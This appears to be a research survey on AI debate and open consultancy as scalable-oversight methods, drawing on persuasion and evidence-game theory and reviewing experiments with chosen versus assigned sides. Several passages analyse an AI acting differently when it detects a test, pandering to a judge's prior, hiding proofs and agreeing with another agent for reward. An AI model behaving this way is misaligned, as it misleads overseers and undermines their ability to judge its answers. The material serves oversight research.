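Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, treat the sender's rule as an algorithm that takes the facts as input and outputs a signal, possibly at random. A trained model with fixed weights fits this description well. The receiver must also know the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of clinical trials, whose designs researchers have to register before enrolling any patients. An experimenter can estimate a model's rule by asking it questions with known answers and counting how often it defends A when A is right and when A is wrong. Dughmi and Xu mention another reason to treat the sender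 as bound, which is that a sender who deals with the same receivers many times has to protect its credibility. That could apply to a model that answers millions of questions, but only if people eventually find out which answers were wrong.

A model with fixed weights can still behave one way when it detects a test and another way in use. An experiment described by Frechette (2017) has a similar structure. The sender chooses a rule that the receiver can see, then learns the facts and may secretly revise the message. The receiver gets the message from the original rule with probability $\rho$ and the revised message otherwise.

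Suppose a model follows its tested rule on 80% of real questions ($\rho=0.8$) and always defends A on the rest. If tests show that it defends A on 3/7 of the questions where B is right, it will defend A on 54% of such questions in real use. If a judge trusts the tests and adopts A whenever the model defends it, the judge will be right only 62% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the model.

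A judge who knows about the other 20% would reject A. But a model that anticipated this could lower its tested rate of false defences to 2/7, which would bring the rate on real questions back to 3/7. The judge would again adopt A on 60% of questions and be right on 70%. The model's test results would improve, but the judge would be no more accurate. If the model followed its tested rule on fewer than 57% of real questions, the judge should not adopt A even if the model had a perfect test record. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show more generally that persuasion can be robust to imperfect commitment when the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique.

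Even if the model never notices that it is being tested, the test questions may be unrepresentative, because people can only label questions whose answers they can find out. Suppose the model always defends A when A is right. When B is right, it defends A on 10% of the labelled questions and 60% of the harder, unlabelled ones. If A is right on 30% of both kinds, the model's choice of A should leave the judge 81% sure that A is right on the labelled questions, but only 42% sure on the unlabelled ones.

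In some AI safety models, the AI cannot bind itself this way. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues study an AI whose advice reaches both an attacker and a defender in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026). They assume that the AI cannot commit to staying silent, and note that their results therefore do not carry over to Bayesian persuasion.

### A judge committed to a rule

The judge can also commit in advance. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) models a listener who announces which arguments it will accept. A speaker who always wants acceptance then chooses what to show. In one example, each of five facts is equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener should accept if at least three facts support the speaker, but the speaker has time to show only two. In a debate about a story, the facts could be five passages, of which the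 debater may quote two.

A judge who accepts any two supporting passages is wrong in 10 of the 32 equally likely cases, those with exactly two supporting passages. A better rule divides the passages into a group of three and a group of two, and requires both quotations to come from the same group. Whenever three passages support the agent, at least two of them share a group, so every good case passes. Only 4 bad cases pass, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule makes fewer errors.

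The judge has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the agent, even though the rule looks arbitrary because a pair of quotations from different groups is just as genuine. Agents with good cases can always offer a pair from one group, so only an agent with a bad case needs to offer a mixed pair. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that in every finite problem of this kind, the judge would be willing to follow the best rule even if nothing bound the judge to it.

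Glazer and Rubinstein had already found this in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) for a listener who can check one of two claims. Suppose two witnesses have each given one of three accounts, with all nine combinations equally likely. A judge should release the suspect if the accounts differ, but has time to question only one witness. The suspect's lawyer, who knows both accounts, reports what each witness said. The judge tosses a coin to decide whom to question, and releases the suspect if the reported accounts differ and that witness confirms the report. When the accounts actually match, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge catches this half the time. The judge therefore errs in 1/6 of cases, compared with 2/9 under the best rule without a coin toss.

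Commitment becomes valuable when the judge has a third option. In an example adapted from a counterexample in the 2006 paper, A is right 40% of the time and B 60%, and the judge can refer the question to an expert. The judge gains 1 for a right verdict, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for a referral. The agent most prefers a verdict of A, then a verdict of B, then a referral. When B is right, the agent has a proof of B, which it can hide.

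If the judge can commit to a rule in advance, its best rule is to adopt B if it sees the proof and refer the question otherwise, which earns 0.6 on average. The agent shows the proof to avoid a referral, so silence means that A is right. But once the agent has stayed silent, the judge would rather adopt A than refer the question, and an agent that expected the judge to do so would hide the proof. A judge who cannot commit earns 0.2, no more than it would by always adopting B.

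### When commitment adds nothing

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) extends the result from yes-or-no decisions to graded rewards. In its example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with bad news hide it, so the dean pays 90 to those who show good news and 50 to those who show nothing.

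A dean who could commit to a pay scale in advance would do no better than one who sets pay after hearing from the professors. To get professors with bad news to admit it, the dean would have to pay them at least as much as those who stay silent, even though the ones with bad news are worth less. Hart and colleagues apply this reasoning to the right to remain silent. A court that wants accurate verdicts gains nothing by promising not to hold a defendant's silence against them.

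Their theorem requires the agent to want a higher reward whatever it knows, to be able to reveal everything, and to lean slightly towards telling the whole truth. If the agent can pass for one with less evidence, it must also be able to show anything that other agent could show. For any belief the judge holds, there must be a single best reward, and the judge's payoff must fall steadily on either side of it.

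When professors with different evidence want different things, the dean can benefit from committing to salaries in advance. Suppose half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have bad news, are worth 30 and want a salary as close as possible to 50. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, professors with bad news will disclose it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean pays them correctly and overpays the others by 15. Without commitment, professors with bad news would stay silent, so the dean would pay everyone 45 and be wrong by 15 every time.

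A judge who can only adopt or reject an answer does not meet the condition on rewards. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, shows that the equilibrium Hart and colleagues rely on may then not exist. In Jiang's example, an aircraft maker can hide failed tests from a regulator who approves a design only if it is at least two-thirds likely to be good. If makers always admitted failures, the regulator would approve any design with no reported failures, so makers would start hiding failures. If the regulator instead rejected every such design, hiding would gain nothing, and makers who lean towards the truth would start admitting failures again. Glazer and Rubinstein's result still covers approve-or-reject decisions, so the regulator would not gain from commitment.

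An advocate with an assigned side satisfies the condition on the agent's wishes, because it wants the judge's confidence in that side to be as high as possible whatever the facts are. An agent that always wants A satisfies it for the same reason. An agent that picks its side for an agreement payoff does not, because it wants the judge's confidence in A to be high if it picked A and low if it picked B. This agent also doesn't fit Glazer and Rubinstein's model, where the facts alone determine whether the judge should accept. Here, whether the judge should accept also depends on which side the agent picked.

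Commitment can help a judge facing such an agent, as the example with $q=0.88$ shows. If an unbound judge starts 80% sure of A, the agent always defends A, and the judge is right 80% of the time. If the judge instead commits to giving a score of 0.88 to whichever side the agent picks, the agent no longer has a reason to pander. If it then defends what it believes, the judge is right 88% of the time by adopting its side. The judge has to be bound to these scores because its real confidence would be higher after a choice of A than after a choice of B. The scores only make the agent indifferent between the sides, so the judge also has to reward better arguments to give it a reason to prefer the truth.

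### Scoring the argument as if the side had been assigned

In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposes a rule that binds the judge in advance. When scoring an argument during training, the judge should ignore the fact that the agent chose its side, and report the confidence it would have had if the experimenter had assigned that side. Otherwise, a judge that came to trust the agent completely would give every choice the maximum reward, and training could no longer change the agent's behaviour.

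The incentive weakens well before trust is complete. In the earlier example, the best case for the right answer multiplied an undecided judge's odds by 4, and the best case for the wrong answer by 1.5. A judge who takes the choice of side into account also multiplies the odds by $q/(1-q)$.

| How often the judge thinks the agent picks correctly | Score for defending the right answer | Score for defending the wrong answer | Difference |
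|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (choice ignored) | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 70% | 90% | 78% | 13 points |
| 88% | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.4 points |

Now suppose the agent gains 0.05 from defending a wrong answer. If the judge ignores the agent's choice of side, defending a wrong answer lowers the agent's score by 0.20, so it always defends the right one. If the judge takes the choice into account, this loss shrinks as the judge's trust in the agent grows. The agent will settle at defending the right answer about 88% of the time, where the loss in score equals the gain. If it defended the right answer more often, the judge would trust it so much that the loss would be smaller than the gain.

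Rewarding the agent according to the logarithm of the judge's odds would also help. On that scale, the judge's trust in the agent adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference between them doesn't change. This fails if the judge becomes certain or trusts the agent more on one answer than on the other.

Roger's rule does not stop an agent from pandering to a judge who already leans strongly towards one answer. To prevent this, the score would have to reflect only how far the argument moved the judge, not where the judge started.

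### Keeping the score separate from the answer

A score that ignores the agent's choice of side is a poor estimate of whether that side is right. This does not matter if the score is used only to train the agent, because Roger's final answer is the side that the trained agent picks. A more cautious user could also weigh the argument, using a likelihood ratio for the agent's choice that has been measured on labelled questions.

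Under the rule, the judge must report something other than its real belief, so it won't follow the rule unless something enforces it. Roger's method enforces the rule by training the judge on different data. The experimenter finds similar questions with known answers, trains an agent to defend randomly assigned sides, and trains the judge alongside it to guess whether each side is right. A judge model trained only on these cases has had no chance to learn that a chosen side is more likely to be right, and it can't learn this later if the experimenter freezes it after training. People are harder to bind this way, because they can work out that a model chose its own answer.

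An experimenter could also mix the two kinds of case by secretly assigning half of the sides at random and letting the agent choose the rest. Even if the agent always chose correctly, a judge who could not tell the cases apart should multiply the odds by only 3. The right answer would then score 92% and the wrong one 82%, which leaves a difference of 10 points without asking the judge to ignore anything. The drawback is that the agent would get practice in defending wrong answers.

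Several things can break the separation. The experimenter might retrain the judge on cases where the agent chose its side, and the judge would then learn to trust the choice. The reward might come from ordinary users, who know that the model picked its own answer. The agent might also reveal that it chose. In one of Roger's variants, the agent reasons openly before settling on a side. Roger suggests that a judge could take this as a sign of good faith, but a judge who gives credit for it is again rewarding the choice.

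If the judge is frozen, the agent can keep learning which errors the judge makes. Correcting those errors takes new labelled questions with assigned sides, and these must resemble the questions the agent will be used on. A judge trained on random assignments may also trust a plausible argument too much, because it has seen many wrong answers that no agent would choose to defend.

Finally, a judge may stop paying attention. A researcher commenting on Roger's post expected that it would take some effort to keep judges from deferring too early to a model that had become fairly trustworthy. The researcher suggested concentrating supervision on cases where the model errs, which would move the chance that its side is correct back towards 50%. The experimenter would need some way to find those cases without already knowing the answers.

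## What an opponent's side adds

A second agent can help find the questions a model gets wrong, because two agents who disagree can't both be right. But disagreement is evidence of a mistake only if the second agent was free to agree.

### Assigned opponents, forced opponents and free ones

Suppose each agent picks the right answer on 84% of questions when it can choose its side, as Kenton and colleagues' model did on questions with no hidden text. If the experimenter assigns the sides instead, the judge learns nothing from them about which answer is right.

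In open debate, an undecided judge who knows which debater is the protagonist should begin 84% sure of the protagonist's answer. The opponent argues against whichever answer the protagonist chooses, so its opposition is not evidence against that answer. A judge who mistook the opponent's side for an independent opinion would give the two choices equal weight and return to 50%.

If both agents choose freely, and their errors are independent, the probability that an answer they agree on is right is

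$$\frac{0.84^2}{0.84^2+0.16^2}=0.965$$

The two agents agree on 73% of questions. On the other 27%, one is right and the other is wrong, and the judge has no reason yet to prefer either.

| Design | Probability that an answer is right, before any argument |
|---|---|
| Both sides assigned | 50% for each answer |
| One chooser and a forced opponent, judge knows who chose | 84% for the chooser's answer |
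| One chooser and a forced opponent, judge doesn't know who chose | 50% for each answer |
| Two free choosers who agree | 96.5% with independent errors, 84% with identical errors |
| Two free choosers who disagree | 50% for each answer |

The second agent does not raise deference accuracy. A judge who adopted every agreed answer and tossed a coin over the rest would be right 84% of the time, the same as with one agent. The judge does learn which questions to focus on, however. If the judge can use the arguments to settle 75% of the disagreements correctly, its overall accuracy rises to 91%.

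The second agent's choice of side is informative even if that agent is less accurate than the first. If it is right 70% of the time, again with independent errors, the first agent's answer is 92% likely to be right when the two agree and 69% likely when they disagree.

When a critic sees the first agent's answer before taking a side, its choice isn't independent of that answer. How much its side tells the judge depends on how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. A critic that always agrees adds no information. If a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability that the first agent is right from 84% to 92%, and its disagreement lowers it to 47%.

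### When both agents make the same mistake

Debate experiments often use two copies of one model, and copies tend to fail on the same questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured average error correlations of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. The table applies these figures to two agents who are each right 84% of the time. The last column assumes that the judge settles three-quarters of disagreements correctly, which may be optimistic, since agents are more likely to disagree about hard questions.

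| Pair of agents | Correlation of errors | How often they agree | Accuracy when they agree | Judge's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 73% | 96.5% | 91% |
| Different families | 0.47 | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Same family | 0.52 | 87% | 89% | 87% |
| One model, asked twice | 0.68 | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 100% | 84% | 84% |

So a second copy adds about two points to the judge's accuracy, and a model from another family adds about four. These figures are rough because the correlations come from particular models and benchmarks.

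Two-answer questions also lack a safeguard that Liu relies on. When a question has many possible answers, two models that are both wrong will often give different answers, and the disagreement alerts the judge. With only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong have to give the same one. Agreement can mislead even on questions with more options. When four models from different families all gave the same answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems but only 77% of the time on GPQA. Liu found that in their shared errors on GPQA, the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

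More capable models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

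Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar overlap in a small comparison of models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong answer on ten of the 15 GPQA questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as chance would predict. Agreement among one model's repeated answers was even weaker evidence that they were right. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers to a GPQA question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

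Adding agents doesn't remove the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight models acting as judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. An average correlation of about 0.2 between judges is enough to produce this effect. Shared errors persisted across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

A critic has to check an answer, and models are often lenient with answers like their own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong solutions from themselves or their own family more often, but were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Filtering answers through a checker helped most when the checker and solver came from different families.

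It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from using a different checker and how much from using a better one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts generated by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, which may simply have been a better reviewer.

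### When both agents have the same incentive

Two agents who are free to choose their sides may also agree because they are rewarded for agreement. If the judge starts 80% sure of A, both may pander by choosing A, and their agreement then leaves the judge 80% sure. Measuring the agents' errors by asking them plain questions would not reveal this pandering.

Making the agents compete does not restore the independence of their choices. Suppose they split the reward if they choose the same answer, and otherwise the winner of the debate takes all of it. An agent whose rival has picked A should pick B only if it expects B to beat A more than half the time. If both agents can predict the judge, both will pick whichever answer would win a debate. Their agreement is then as reliable as the debate's verdict would have been, so the judge should not count it as two independent opinions.

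An opponent forced to argue the other side has no incentive to agree with the protagonist. Its similarity to the protagonist can even help, because a copy has the same information, including any evidence the protagonist would benefit from hiding.

### How opposition protects a trusting judge

In economics, Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant verifiable evidence. A sophisticated judge who knows what the parties want and what evidence they might have may not need competition, because it is enough to be sceptical when a party stays silent. For a judge who lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition is not always enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The judge can then take the evidence at face value, provided that for every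 wrong verdict, some party prefers the right one and can prove that it is right.

In the earlier example with proofs, a trusting judge who heard one assigned agent was right 63% of the time when half of the questions had a proof ($h=0.5$), and 73% of the time when 90% did ($h=0.9$). Now suppose the judge hears an agent assigned to each side, and both agents have the proof whenever one exists. The agent on the correct side always shows it, so the trusting judge's accuracy rises to 75% and 95%, the same as a sophisticated judge gets from one agent.

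An opponent assigned to the other side also prevents the protagonist from hiding a proof to pander to the judge. If the judge starts 80% sure of A and $h=0.5$, a lone agent could win by defending A even when it holds a proof of B. An opponent assigned to B would produce that proof, raising accuracy from 80% to 90%. If two agents can choose their sides and both would rather defend A, the proof may stay hidden.

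The protection depends on the opponent having the evidence and the judge being able to check it. If only the protagonist knows of a proof, the opponent cannot reveal it.

When the parties have different evidence, a judge can still learn from silence by considering which party was more likely to have proof. Hyun Song Shin (1998) uses this point to argue for adversarial arbitration over arbitration in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Suppose A's advocate has a 90% chance of holding a proof of the right answer and B's advocate has a 30% chance, independently. If neither shows a proof, there is only a 12.5% chance that A is right, because A's advocate would probably have had a proof. A judge who adopts B whenever neither shows a proof is right 95% of the time overall, compared with 80% for a judge who investigates alone and has a 60% chance of finding the proof.

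### Why assigned advocates may search harder

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason to assign opposing sides when evidence must first be found, even if an impartial investigator is available. In their model, a decision-maker keeps the default unless the evidence favours one side, and can reward investigators only based on the decision.

Suppose that looking for evidence on either side costs an investigator $c$ and succeeds half the time, and that evidence on both sides cancels out. One investigator handles both sides and earns a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the default. Searching on one side earns the bonus with probability 1/2. Searching on both sides also earns it with probability 1/2, because the second search is as likely to cancel a finding as to supply one. No bonus, however large, makes the second search worthwhile. (If the investigator could hide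 evidence, it might search again after finding nothing, but it would never want to report findings on both sides.)

Each side could instead have its own advocate, who earns a bonus when the decision goes that way. If the other advocate is searching, an advocate who searches wins with probability 1/4, and one who doesn't search cannot win. A bonus of $4c$ is enough to make both search. When each search succeeds only a quarter of the time, a single investigator will do both searches for an average payment of $3c$, but two advocates will do them for a total of $2c$. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that also reward the information provided, and again concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they work as advocates.

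An agent that chooses its side for an agreement payoff resembles the single investigator. Once it has found a good case for one answer, it has little to gain from looking for evidence against that answer. A forced opponent has a reason to look, but its side gives the judge no information. A free critic's choice of side can inform the judge, but the critic may skip the search if agreeing is easy and the payoff is high enough. An untrained model does not literally weigh effort against payoffs, so this argument applies mainly to models trained on the judge's verdicts.

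### When competition reveals less

Opposition can be even more powerful when agents commit in advance to tests whose results the judge will see. In the earlier example of such a commitment, a single agent got the judge to adopt A by leaving the judge exactly 50% sure of A, and the judge was no more accurate than without advice.

Suppose a second agent wants B and can commit to a test of its own. When the judge is 50% sure of A and would adopt it, this agent gains by revealing the truth, because B then wins half the time instead of never. When the judge leans towards B without being certain, the agent that wants A gains by revealing the truth. At least one agent therefore has a reason to reveal more unless the judge already knows the answer. Ravindran and Cui (2022) prove in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that with two possible answers and agents whose interests are strictly opposed,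 every equilibrium reveals the truth unless the agents are indifferent about what the judge learns. In the example, adding the second agent raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 100%.

The result requires agents to have a wide choice of tests. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that more competition never reduces the information revealed if each agent can make the outcome more informative in any way it likes, regardless of what the others do. This holds whatever the agents want. Ravindran and Cui show that when agents have only a few tests to choose from, even strictly opposed agents can reveal less than they would without competition. A debater's choice is limited in this way when the judge can't follow the decisive calculation.

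Disclosure costs can also make an extra agent harmful to the judge. Kartik and colleagues study agents who each have their own evidence and may face a cost for disclosing it. Without that cost, adding a second agent doesn't change what the first one reveals. With the cost, an agent discloses only if silence would leave the judge thinking much worse of its side than the evidence warrants. If another agent's evidence will probably correct the judge anyway, disclosing is less worthwhile, so each agent discloses less. The judge can end up worse off with two agents than with one, even if the two have opposite aims. Tight word limits could have this effect in a debate. If agents are instead penalized for hiding evidence, each discloses more when the other does.

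Competition is also weaker when each agent can reveal information only about its own proposal. In *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025) analyze agents who compete for selection by committing to how much they will reveal about their own quality. Their simplest example can be applied to two agents who each propose a solution with an independent 50% chance of being right. If both revealed everything, the judge would get a right solution 75% of the time. In equilibrium, each only partly reveals its solution's quality, and the judge gets a right one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, across a much wider range of cases, full information is never more than about 22 times as valuable to the judge as the competitive outcome. They also give cases where it is about twice as valuable. In a debate,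 agents aren't limited to revealing information about their own proposals, because they can attack each other's answers.

### Truthful answers in a model of AI debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, ask when two debaters who can choose any answer will choose the true one. In their model, the world is an infinite list of facts, and the right answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of those facts. The debaters know all the facts and answer at the same time. They then take turns revealing $N$ facts each, which they cannot misstate. The judge updates by Bayes' rule but ignores that the debaters selected which facts to reveal. Each debater is scored on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate than its opponent's answer is.

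If the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, both debaters give the true answer in every equilibrium, because either one could reveal every relevant fact alone and so refute any other answer. With $N+1$ relevant facts, this is no longer guaranteed. For some questions the worst-case error is as large as the scale allows, and for others the error averages one half.

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble. One kind is unfair because one answer takes longer to defend. Suppose a derivation is sound only if all ten of its steps are, and the judge gives each step an even chance. The derivation is sound, but each debater has only five turns. If one debater spends all five confirming steps, the judge still gives only a $(1/2)^5$, or 3%, chance that the other five are all sound. The opponent can keep it at 3% by talking about something else. Both debaters foresee this,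 so both answer that the derivation has a 3% chance of being sound.

Other debates are unstable. If the answer depends on whether the number of true facts in a list is odd or even, the judge stays at 50% until the last fact is revealed, and debaters without enough turns will both answer 50%. A debater can also distract by pointing to an apparent flaw that its opponent can explain only by using a turn.

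Kovařík and Carey also treat questions where each fact is a separate piece of evidence for or against a claim. Each debater then reveals its strongest pieces, and there is only one equilibrium answer, which may still be wrong. Suppose ten facts each double the odds of a claim, two facts each divide them by four, and the judge starts undecided. All twelve facts together make the claim 98% likely. If each debater can reveal only two, the judge ends up at 20%, which is also the answer both debaters give in equilibrium.

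In all these cases the debaters agree because they can predict what the judge will conclude, so their agreement is no more reliable than the judge's final estimate. An experimenter can check a debate by swapping the speaking order. Kovařík and Carey show that if the order makes a large difference to the debaters' scores, the debate is probably far from the truth. This check would miss the unfair derivation and the ten weak facts, because the order makes no difference there.

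### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested a proposer and a critic who were both free to choose a side, since the critic could agree with the proposed solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right, and they compared this setup with open consultancy. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge could see the problem and the solution, so the critic had no hidden text to quote.

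Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. Each F1 score combines how many of those solutions the judge identifies with how often the judge is correct when it applies that label. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
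|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic helped mostly by leading judges to reject more wrong solutions. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right solutions about as often. On programming tasks, running two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap, so the extra computation probably does not explain the gain.

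The critic's opening statement accounted for the entire gain. Judges who saw only the proposed solution and that statement did as well as judges who also read the rebuttals, and they reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

One of the two conditions Elasky and colleagues identify for a gain is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone. The critic had no meaningful advantage in the two pairings without a gain. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough, since that was true of models in all five pairings.

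The judge also has to check what the critic says, not just summarise it. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings nearly always worked through the problem themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Neither condition was met in these two pairings, so it is unclear from this experiment which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

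The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of the critic's choice of side. The opening statement contains a stance and reasons for it, such as an input that makes the program fail. On the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, as expected if they simply adopted its stance, but their working suggests that they also checked its reasons. An experimenter could separate the effect of the stance from that of the reasons by showing some judges only the word "agree" or "disagree".

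The proposer and critic in each pairing were the same model, so they probably shared blind spots. When the critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions instead of inventing flaws in right ones, especially on the logic puzzles. A critic from another model family might catch more errors, but none of these pairings included one.

### Whether a cooperative critic still tests debate

In a public discussion of the results, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic that reasons privately about whether to agree, and then shares that reasoning, seemed closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to adversarial debate. The researcher accepted that open consultancy may be a more realistic baseline, but thought scalable oversight needs tests in which the agents are adversaries.

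The team agreed that its debates were collaborative rather than adversarial, and planned to train models on both this version and the strictly competitive one. The objection matters because the case for debate depends on what happens when an agent tries to mislead the judge. Elasky and colleagues' models had no particular reason to mislead anyone, so the gains show that an independent check helps a weak judge, but not that competition would restrain a deceptive agent.

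The researcher also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate only because consultancy judges accept more solutions. The team replied that ordinary accuracy had risen by about 8 points on the successful programming pairing and 11 on both logic pairings. The team later added competition mathematics, where the gpt-oss pairing gained from debate, although it had not gained on programming.

The team proposed a training reward that would keep some competition. If the critic disagrees with the proposer, the one the judge picks gains what the other loses. If they agree, both get zero if they are right and a penalty if they are wrong.

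Suppose a win scores 1, and a loss or a shared error scores −1. A critic that knows the solution is wrong scores −1 by agreeing, so it should object even if it has only a small chance of convincing the judge. A critic that knows the solution is right scores 0 by agreeing, so it should object only if it expects to win more than half the time. The penalty for shared errors therefore gives critics a reason to object honestly, but it doesn't deter a false objection that would usually persuade the judge. It also works only for questions whose answers people can eventually check, because someone has to discover that both agents were wrong.

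## Experiments comparing chosen and assigned sides

In the experiments that first made debate look promising, researchers assigned every side. Kenton and colleagues borrowed much of that design for the main open-role study and reused assigned-role transcripts to produce its results. The design of the assigned-role experiments therefore affects what the open-role results can show about a chosen side.

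### Results with assigned sides

In 2023, Michael and colleagues had 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, take turns debating and judging. The debaters had read a story of about 28,000 characters. The judge had not read it and saw only their arguments and up to 250 characters of quotation per speech. A consultant could write and quote twice as much, so that a round of consultancy held as much text as a round of debate. The judge decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always people.

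| Who argued | Judge's accuracy in debate | Judge's accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference between the two human protocols was statistically significant ($p=0.04$), although the team added consultancy only in June, so the participants differed slightly. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, evidence that an opponent would have had a strong incentive to supply.

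Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were therefore right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, or gave good arguments for the other side when questioned, and so revealed that it had been assigned the wrong answer. An agent would probably not give itself away like this if it had chosen the wrong answer because it believed it was right.

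Khan and colleagues used only language models as debaters, and both people and models as judges. The strongest arguments came from GPT-4-Turbo, with the most persuasive of 16 drafts selected at each turn. Transcripts had three rounds and at most 900 words.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate raised accuracy well over half of the way from guessing to that score. People scored ten percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, as they had in the earlier experiment. The gap in final accuracy was about the same in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where the accuracy of people judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

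### Why consultants had an even chance of being wrong

Michael and colleagues split the consultants' sides evenly so that judges would start from the same odds in both protocols. Their own figures show why this matters. If half of the human consultants defended the right answer, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was right, and 60% when it was wrong. Had the consultants been right 84% of the time, and had the judges responded to each kind in the same way, accuracy would have been

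$$0.84\times 0.88+0.16\times 0.60\approx 0.84$$

Consultancy would have matched debate without the judges getting any better at telling right from wrong.

A researcher who had worked on these experiments gave further reasons for the even split in the comments under *Open consultancy*. When an agent is usually right, a judge who always defers to it is already accurate, so there is little room for improvement and differences between protocols are hard to detect. People may also find it harder to stay calibrated when the starting odds are uneven. The researcher had never meant the even split as a practical way to get answers.

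Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that the even split makes consultancy too easy to beat. On their reading, the usual result shows little more than that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. But they don't think letting the agent choose solves the problem. They imagine a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its answers to school mathematics problems, it was right more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score higher than most protocols with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. Its score depends entirely on how current models behave, and later models may behave differently.

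The agent score difference measures how much an agent gains by arguing for the right answer. The experimenter has the agent argue for each answer in turn and compares the rewards. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after the agent argues for it, and gives the wrong answer 0.6 after the agent argues for that one. The agent score difference is then $\log 0.8-\log 0.6$, or about 0.29. This is the convincingness gap on a logarithmic scale, and measuring it requires no assumption about which side the agent would pick.

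Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also offer a simple model of the choice. If $\Delta$ is the score difference, the agent picks the right answer with probability

$$q=\frac{e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1+e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

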